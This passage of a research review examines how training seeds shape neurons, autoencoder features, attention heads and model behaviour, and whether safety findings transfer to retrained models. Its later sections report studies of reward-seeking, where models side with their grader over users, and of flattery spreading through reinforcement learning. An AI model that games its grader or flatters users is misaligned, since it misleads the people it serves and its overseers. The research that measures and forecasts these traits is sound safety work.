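Most of these neurons have a clear role. Many respond to a single word or piece of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have neurons that respond to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to a comma as the previous token, to plurals, or to places in Canada. Some are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons make a group of tokens more likely, and suppression neurons make a group less likely.

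In all five copies, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onwards, and suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. This pattern includes neurons that have no close match in the other copies. As with the even spread of frequencies in modular addition, the overall distribution recurs across seeds even though the seed determines what each neuron does.

Copies with few matching neurons may still compute the same things, because one network may use a single neuron for something that another spreads over many. Earlier studies, mostly of image models, had found signs of this. Gurnee and colleagues cite one in which networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions within them. (A subspace is all the points that can be reached by combining a few directions, as two directions can reach every point on a flat sheet.) In another,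 researchers joined parts of different image networks with very little loss of performance. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does, and suggested repeating their experiments with features.

### Features and the two seeds behind them

To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that they train to describe a model's internal values. Let h be the list of values at one point in the model. The autoencoder computes

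z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. The list z is usually much longer than h, but nearly all of its entries are zero for any given input. In the common TopK version, σ keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is a feature. One feature might be active on percent signs, for example. The corresponding column of W_dec is the feature's direction in the model.

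An autoencoder has its own random starting weights, so both the model's seed and the autoencoder's seed affect which features a researcher finds. If two autoencoders find different features in the same model, the model's seed can't be the reason.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the autoencoder's seed. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features of one with those of the other to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and decoder weights. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder misses features that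 another would find.

The match is much closer for small autoencoders. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared pairs of autoencoders on a Gemini model that converts texts into lists of numbers. They used the same cutoff of 0.7, but applied it only to the directions in W_dec.

| Features in each autoencoder | Active at once (k) | Features matched | Share matched |
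|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

Although the share of matched features falls, their number rises 38-fold. This fits Peng and colleagues' theory that a model has a fixed set of basic features and larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. They found that about 70% of the features in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one they trained, and that these tended to be the more common features.

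Part of the drop at the largest size may come from k, which doubled at the same time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the effect of k separately, using autoencoders with 16,384 features on the language model GPT-2. When k rose from 32 to 64, the share of features that reappeared in at least 95% of other runs fell from 62% to 52%, a smaller drop than the one in the table.

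*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports almost no agreement, with only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matching across autoencoder seeds, also with a cutoff of 0.7. The study required a unique match, which is stricter than finding any similar feature. But the matching rule probably doesn't fully explain the low agreement, because Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found that requiring one-to-one pairs changed their results very little. Differences in training may matter too, since both teams found that longer training made autoencoders agree more.

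### What the unstable features have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each feature recurs. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. More training reduced this share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features were also active less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns such as capital letters or word fragments, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

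Although the unstable features differed between runs, together they covered much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a direction they found in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, so the seed determines which set an autoencoder learns.

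This is one way a feature can be contingent without any difference in the model, although the experiment doesn't show that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has this cause. The autoencoder's settings also affect how many features are stable. With an older design that uses ReLU instead of TopK, 81% of the features were stable, compared with 52% for TopK, but the older design reconstructed GPT-2's values less accurately.

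Stability depends on what the model has learned. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic methods still produced plausible descriptions of that model's features, so a plausible description is not enough to show that a feature is real.

None of these studies compared models that differ only in their seed, so we can't tell from them whether a language model would learn the same features again from another seed. Peng and colleagues compared the Gemini model with one from Nvidia, using autoencoders with 131,072 features. The activity of about 11,000 features, or 8%, correlated at 0.7 or more across the two models, and 27,000 features reached 0.5 or more. But the two models differ in much more than their seed, and part of the mismatch must come from the autoencoders.

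Researchers could separate the effect of the model's seed from that of the autoencoder's seed by training several autoencoders on each of several copies of a model, with the copies trained from different seeds. If features matched less often between copies than between autoencoders on the same copy, the gap would measure the effect of the model's seed. If they matched equally often, the model's seed would make no detectable difference to the features.

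### Attention heads and circuits

Researchers can also match parts by what they do. An attention head, for example, determines how much information each token takes from itself and from each earlier token. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again, the head finds the token that followed "Marie" the first time and makes "Curie" more likely. The induction head depends on a previous-token head, which gives each position information about the token just before it.

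*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) summarizes evidence that induction heads appear in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and similar relative depths. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of one small model and found that the second-layer heads developed very similar responses to induction patterns in all four. One reason for this regularity is that text contains many repeated sequences, so a model that can continue them makes better predictions.

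Trott then studied previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds for each. He measured the average weight each head gave to the previous token and tracked the highest value among each model's heads during training. This value rose at about step 1,000 in nearly every run, after about two billion tokens of training. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, but any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Even models of different sizes averaged 0.95.

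The location of these heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, with 14 million weights, they formed in the third layer for some seeds and in the fourth for others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) similarly found that the same model's ability to work out the meaning of ambiguous words developed in much the same way for every seed, but the heads most important for this were in different layers.

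Heads within a layer have no natural order, so it doesn't matter if head 2 in one model matches head 5 in another. A head's layer does matter, because each layer works on the output of the ones before it. The settings seem to determine whether previous-token heads form and roughly when, while the seed affects which layer they form in. Trott identified the heads only by where they direct attention, so they may not have the same effect on each model's predictions.

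In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained 26 designs of small language models, most of them from 50 seeds each, to compare heads without choosing a function in advance. They compared each head's attention weights with those of every head in the same layer of another run and kept the highest cosine similarity. In one eight-layer design, the average was close to 1 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least consistent.

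These cosine similarities can be high even for very different heads. If one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and another attends only to the current token, their similarity is 0.68 for a text of five tokens and 0.30 for a text of 50. Bali and colleagues report that heads look less stable on longer texts, and at least part of that drop may be due to the measure. This effect of text length doesn't explain the difference between layers, since they used the same texts for every layer.

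They found that replacing Adam with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads considerably more consistent across seeds in the deeper models, with almost no change in performance. Hyperparameters can therefore affect how much depends on the seed, even when the resulting models predict text about equally well.

The researchers also compared the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and found it more stable than the heads. This would make sense if different sets of heads can add up to similar totals. But the researchers measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment (CKA), whose scores aren't on the same scale as the cosine similarities they used for the heads, which weakens the comparison.

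### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Measures such as CKA compare all of a layer's activity at once, without matching individual parts. We can also check which inputs each model treats as similar. For every input, we list the k other inputs with the closest internal values in each model, then calculate the share that appears on both lists. If each model lists ten neighbours for a photograph and three are on both lists, the score for that photograph is 0.3. This works even if one model processes photographs and the other processes their captions.

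Minyoung Huh and colleagues used this measure in 2024 to argue for the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the models have different architectures or are trained on different kinds of data. Models with different architectures come from separate training runs, so any agreement between them holds despite different random seeds as well as different architectures.

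Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can seem more alike for two reasons that have nothing to do with convergence:

- **Width.** For CKA and similar measures, the score of two unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs. Wider models therefore get higher scores by chance.
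- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. If the scores were independent, normally distributed noise, the best would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's, then recalculated the final score. They repeated this many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. After this correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared. The models still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis instead, that only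 these local relationships converge.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) extends this result from close neighbours to the wider arrangement of the inputs, using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a later comparison of these hypotheses, reports that larger models shared more links, but that the trend weakened when the links also had to be similar in length. Again, the models were more alike in which inputs were connected than in the exact distances between them.

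Even the agreement on neighbours may be modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison between image and language models with about a million image-text pairs instead of 1,024. The larger set makes the test harder because a model's nearest neighbours are then all very similar items. The overlap was only about 1%, and the tendency of better language models to agree more with the image model became weaker. This overlap is far above the 0.001% expected by chance for ten neighbours among a million items, but it shows agreement only on broad categories, not on fine distinctions.

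### Similar representations and different algorithms

Modular addition shows why none of these scores can establish that two models compute in the same way. In the earlier example of addition modulo 12, the nearest neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, but 7 and 9 at frequency 5. The neighbours of every other number also differ completely, so two networks using these frequencies share no nearest neighbours and score 0, even though they use the same algorithm.

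Embeddings can also score as similar when the algorithms differ. An exact Clock and an exact Pizza with the same frequency place the numbers on the same circle, so their embeddings score 1. But they combine the two inputs differently, and only the Pizza performs poorly when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. Real networks use several frequencies, which would make the scores less extreme but wouldn't remove the problem.

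We can recognize both errors here because we know the algorithms. In a language model, a low score might mean a different method or only a different choice of features, and a high score might hide a difference in how the model uses those features. The evidence from larger models is therefore compatible with weak universality but can't confirm it. Stronger evidence would come from changing corresponding parts of two models and checking whether their outputs change in the same way.

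### The shortage of repeated runs

Such tests need collections of the same model trained with different seeds, and few exist. The largest public collection used here is *PolyPythias*, for which van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 more Pythia models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes. They compared benchmark scores, internal representations and how the weights changed during training. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

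Stable benchmark scores still leave room for differences at every finer level, and ten runs are too few to rule out rare failures.

The largest Pythia model in Trott's comparison has 410 million weights, about a twentieth as many as Llama 3 8B, and the leading models are even larger than that. Gurnee and colleagues also used small models because training several large ones is expensive. Trott notes that most models are available with only one seed. Zhao and colleagues reduced the cost by resetting only two layers of a trained model, so their runs weren't fully independent.

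Without repeated large runs, it is hard to say whether models become more or less alike across seeds as they grow. GPT-2 medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, and Bali and colleagues found that the middle layers differed more in deeper models. But larger models are more alike in which inputs they represent as neighbours, at least in small comparison sets. Both trends could continue, with the broad organization becoming more predictable and individual parts less so, but the evidence that individual parts become less predictable comes from models with at most a few hundred million weights.

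## What does this allow us to predict about a network's behaviour?

In modular addition, we can use a network's algorithm to predict what kind of mistake it is prone to, and its key frequencies to predict which sums are at risk. Two networks that each use the Pizza algorithm at a single frequency both have trouble with inputs that lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. But if their frequencies differ, different pairs of inputs lie nearly opposite each other, so the networks have trouble with different sums.

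### Where a Pizza network is weakest

In the Pizza formula, frequency k adds to the correct answer's logit with a strength of |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. This is smallest when the remainder of k(a − b) divided by p is as close as possible to p/2. For p = 59, that remainder is 29 or 30. At frequency 3, inputs 10 apart give 3 × 10 = 30, so the network is weakest on sums such as 5 + 15. At frequency 17, inputs 26 apart give 17 × 26 = 442, which leaves a remainder of 29, so the weak sums include 5 + 31.

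Each frequency has one weak distance, and each distance from 1 to 29 is weak for exactly one frequency. Someone who knows only the settings can therefore predict that a single-frequency Pizza circuit will be weakest on 118 of the 3,481 possible pairs. But because every frequency is equally likely when the modulus is prime, they have a 1 in 29 chance of guessing the weak distance.

The weakness is harder to see when a network uses several frequencies. The table uses the frequencies of the three main circles that Zhong and colleagues found in their Pizza network. Each wave has strength 1 before the Pizza factor reduces it.

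| Distance between inputs | Strength at frequency 3 | At frequency 17 | At frequency 44 | Gap to best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 26 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

All the gaps are positive, so an exact Pizza gets every sum right, and an ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish it from a Clock. But the gaps are smallest at the three weak distances and about 0.2 or more at every other distance. If noise disturbed the logits, we would expect the first errors on inputs 26 apart.

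Suppose a tester disturbs this network and finds errors on inputs 10 apart. Another Pizza network with three frequencies will also have three weak distances, but the chance that 10 is one of them is 3 in 29, or about 10%. The tester can find the new network's weak distances by measuring its frequencies and using the formula.

### Same test score, different grammar

We can test a modular-addition network on every possible input, but a language model has a practically unlimited number of possible inputs. Researchers usually test a model on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. A high score on those examples is little help in predicting how the model will handle other kinds.

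In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much a network's behaviour can vary with the seed. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the MNLI dataset (fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task). All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT, and the seed affected only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

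The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On held-back MNLI examples, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a dataset with many examples where simple shortcuts give the wrong answer. One such shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. A network using this shortcut would label "The lawyer visited the doctor" as following from "The doctor visited the lawyer".

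| Examples that the shortcuts get wrong | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Sentence with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Clause after a word such as "unless" | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

The networks only had to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, so guessing would score 50%. All of them failed on passive sentences, so we can predict this failure for networks trained with the same settings, data and pretrained weights. Their scores on sentences with swapped subjects and objects vary with the random seed. Predicting one network's swap score from another's would typically be off by about 24 points. Using the mean of all the runs would reduce that error to 17 points, which is still large.

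The amount of variation we see also depends on how finely we divide the examples. McCoy and colleagues describe performance as reasonably consistent in five of their six main categories, but one of those five includes the "unless" sentences, on which scores ranged from 14% to 70%. Averaging these with more consistent sentence types hid most of the variation.

Later work linked these differences to the networks' weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 networks by mode connectivity. Two networks are connected if the loss stays low along some path between their weights. The grouping produced essentially the same two groups as dividing the networks by their scores on the word-overlap examples. The networks that used grammar were in one low-loss region, and those that treated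 a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words were in another.

The weights can therefore contain information about behaviour that ordinary test scores don't measure. The same might be true of Ly and Gong's image classifiers, which they compared on ordinary test images.

The training data can also affect which rule a network learns. Qin and colleagues (2024), cited in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), varied the grammatical complexity of the training sentences and found that the mix determined whether models learned rules based on sentence structure or superficial shortcuts. An outcome that depends on the seed might therefore become predictable if the data contained more examples on which the competing rules disagree.

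### Shared failures and individual failures

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Such networks may behave very differently elsewhere. The paper contrasts this with structural failures, which come from a mismatch between the training data and the intended use. In one such failure, a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. We expect other networks trained on the same images to learn this shortcut too, whatever their seed.

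D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same design repeatedly, checking that the networks had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data, then testing them under unusual conditions. They used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of a larger classifier called BiT. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

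| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Choosing the copy with the highest accuracy on ordinary images wouldn't help much, because that accuracy had no clear correlation with accuracy on the altered images. BiT scored 36 points higher than ResNet-50 on pixelated images, a much larger difference than the seed made. We can therefore predict most of the result here from the settings and training data, whereas the BERT networks differed widely even with the same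 settings and data.

The BiT figures don't isolate the effect of the seed. All 30 copies started from the same pretrained model, but D'Amour and colleagues drew the new starting weights from three distributions, with ten runs for each. The choice of distribution is a hyperparameter, so it may account for some of the variation.

The team also tested medical classifiers, training ten copies of each. The eye disease models varied more in accuracy between copies when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data. The evidence is weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its copies seemed to differ more than chance would explain on one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), but with four tests, there is about an 11% chance of getting at least one result this strong by luck.

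Copies can also differ in test accuracy because the test set is limited in size. Two networks may be equally accurate in the long run, but one happens to get more of the borderline test examples right. Jordan separated the two effects by fine-tuning a small and a large version of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the small version and 2.24 for the large one. Jordan estimated that an unlimited test set would reduce these to 0.21 and 2.08. So most of the variation in the small version came from the limited test set, but copies of the large version mostly differed in their long-run accuracy.

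The differences McCoy and colleagues found are too large to come from the chance selection of test examples. Even with only 100 examples of swapped subjects and objects, chance selection would give a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with the 17 they measured.

### Same answer, different evidence

McCoy and colleagues varied the classifier's starting weights and the data order together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Apicella and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time in their September 2026 study, and also examined which parts of an input the networks relied on. They took pairs of networks that gave the same answer to the same input, used four methods to estimate how much each input feature contributed, and counted how many of the top features the two networks shared.

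On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in their data order or dropout pattern. The differences were smaller on images. Apicella and colleagues caution that these feature-importance estimates don't establish how the networks compute their answers. But if two networks rely on different features, a change in the data that affects only one of those features could make them disagree, so their agreement on ordinary data would be a poor guide to how they behave when the data change.

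The number of accurate networks is also a poor guide to how much they differ. On tabular data, changing only the data order usually produced the most networks close to the best accuracy, but their predictions differed less than those of networks with different starting weights.

These experiments used ordinary test data, so they don't show which source of randomness matters most outside the training distribution. Researchers could find out by testing the same networks on altered inputs.

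### Does a safety finding carry over to a retrained model?

Developers often retrain their models, but a safety evaluation directly covers only the model tested. If the settings and data cause a failure, a retrained copy will probably have it too, as with BERT and passive sentences. If the failure depends on the seed, the copy may not have it, or may have a different one. The same is true of good results. If one BERT network handles 66% of the swapped sentences correctly, the next run may handle none of them.

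Similar scores on ordinary benchmarks don't show which of these cases applies, so evaluators have to repeat the specific safety test on the retrained model unless they have already found that the property it measures is stable across many runs.

A result may fail to replicate because of something other than the seed, such as how much reinforcement learning the model has had. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking, in which a model tries to please whatever grades it instead of doing the intended task. They took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. They used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

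*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported that the effect didn't appear in Olmo 3, an open model. The different model, data or training procedure could explain the result. To find out whether the seed matters, researchers would need to repeat the reinforcement learning on one model with several seeds and apply the test to each resulting model.

### Forecasting traits from training conditions

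If evaluators could predict which traits training will favour, they could rely less on repeated tests. Several recent attempts to predict this borrow from population genetics, which studies how traits spread through a population. They treat the answers a model might give as a population in which reinforcement learning makes some answers more common and others rarer.

*Trait Hitchhiking* uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the strength of a trait in an answer, T its average over all the model's answers, and ω the factor by which one training step multiplies an answer's probability. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), each answer's trait score stays fixed, so the equation is:

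T_new − T_old = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. For example, suppose half of the answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.8. The share of flattering answers then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the covariance is 0.1. Flattery can spread this way without earning any reward itself, if it often occurs in answers that earn reward for another reason.

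The paper illustrates this with a small artificial model in which rewards rise identically under several conditions, but the trait develops differently because its relationship to the rewarded answers differs. Someone who saw only the reward curve couldn't predict the trait. The equation alone doesn't provide a forecast either, because ω is known only after each training step.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts a real forecast. It starts from the model before reinforcement learning and combines how common a behaviour already is with how much the reward favours it. The report found that the starting model is informative about safety-related behaviours, but that reinforcement learning can change how common they are dramatically. For the reward R, it gives this equation:

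dR/dt = κη σ_R

Here κη is a constant for the training procedure, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards for different answers to the same prompt. If all answers earn the same reward, σ_R is 0 and progress stops, because training doesn't reinforce any answer over the others. With rewards of 0 and 1, σ_R is 0.5 when half of the answers succeed and about 0.1 when 1% do, so learning starts at about a fifth of the speed when 1% succeed.

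The Beam researchers fitted the constant on a single run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would improve in 318 runs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual improvements, accounting for about 62% of the variance. The forecast depends on the reward and the starting model, so it could help developers compare reward designs before training. Measuring how much of the remaining error comes from the seed would require repeated runs with the same reward and starting model, like those Kataria used for grokking times.

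Rare behaviours may be especially sensitive to the seed. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one answer in 10,000, and the model produces 5,000 answers early in training. About 39% of runs would then produce it at least once, and the others would have had no chance to reinforce it. Reinforcement learning can also amplify early differences. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, similar to the one that lets a leading frequency outgrow the others in modular addition. "Initialisation" here means the model that enters reinforcement learning, already shaped by earlier training, rather than random starting weights.

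The most general of these attempts aims to predict what kind of strategy a model will adopt. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training procedures. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward, because a habit that works in only one environment is reinforced only there.

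*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model. In this model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when initial probability and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, so every tenfold drop in the initial probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor. Like the boundary between Clock and Pizza, this one predicts which settings lead to which strategy. In a real model, the boundary might be less sharp, and two seeds close to it might lead to different strategies.

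### Is the seed just noise?

Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds must choose what needs explaining. When researchers average over runs, they treat the details of each seed as "noise to be averaged over, not signal to be accounted for". Biderman and colleagues don't object to this in principle, since they want theories to describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across runs, but they want researchers to choose that level deliberately and test whether it is the right one.

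Averaging error rates across Pizza networks can hide a weakness they share. Each network makes more errors at certain distances between its two inputs, but these distances depend on the network's frequency, which differs between seeds. With a prime modulus, they are equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 29, so averaging over many networks would make all distances look equally difficult. To see what the networks have in common, we need to multiply each distance by the network's own frequency before averaging. The weak distances of single-frequency circuits would then line up near p/2, and averaging would make the pattern clearer.

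Averages across runs can be misleading for language models too. The mean score on swapped subjects and objects was 19%, but some networks got none right and one got 66% right. A histogram of the runs would be more useful than the mean, and a measurement that identifies which networks use grammar would be better still.

Some researchers doubt that a theory of training is possible because training is so random. Biderman and colleagues reply that thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to make good predictions about random processes. This is a good answer if the goal is to predict the results of many runs. But people usually use only one of the resulting models, and a statistical theory can give only the odds that this model has a dangerous trait, so evaluators still need to examine the model itself.

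### How many runs are enough?

Small samples of training runs can easily miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, even a sample of 100, the number McCoy and colleagues used, has a 37% chance of missing it. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 runs.

Each additional run is also less useful than the last. Apicella and colleagues estimated how precisely pools of different sizes measure the share of networks that come close to the best accuracy. The typical standard deviation of the estimate was 9.7 percentage points with 10 networks and 3.2 with 100, so training ten times as many networks reduced the uncertainty to about a third.

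Retraining large models that often takes too much compute. Repeating only the last stage of training, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT, takes much less but misses any variation from the earlier stages. They suspected that their networks would have differed even more if they had also repeated BERT's original training.

Another option is to measure a model while it trains. Biderman and colleagues describe earlier research in which partly trained versions of a model were better predictors of what it would memorize than smaller, fully trained models were. This makes sense because a partly trained version already reflects some effects of the model's seed, while a separate small model doesn't. Still, the method couldn't reliably predict which passages the model would memorize.

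Developers could combine these methods by using many small runs to find which properties vary and which early measurements predict them. They could then take those measurements during the single large run and test the finished model on the properties that remain uncertain. This would work only if the same properties vary in small and large models. Developers could begin to check that with a few repeated runs at intermediate sizes.
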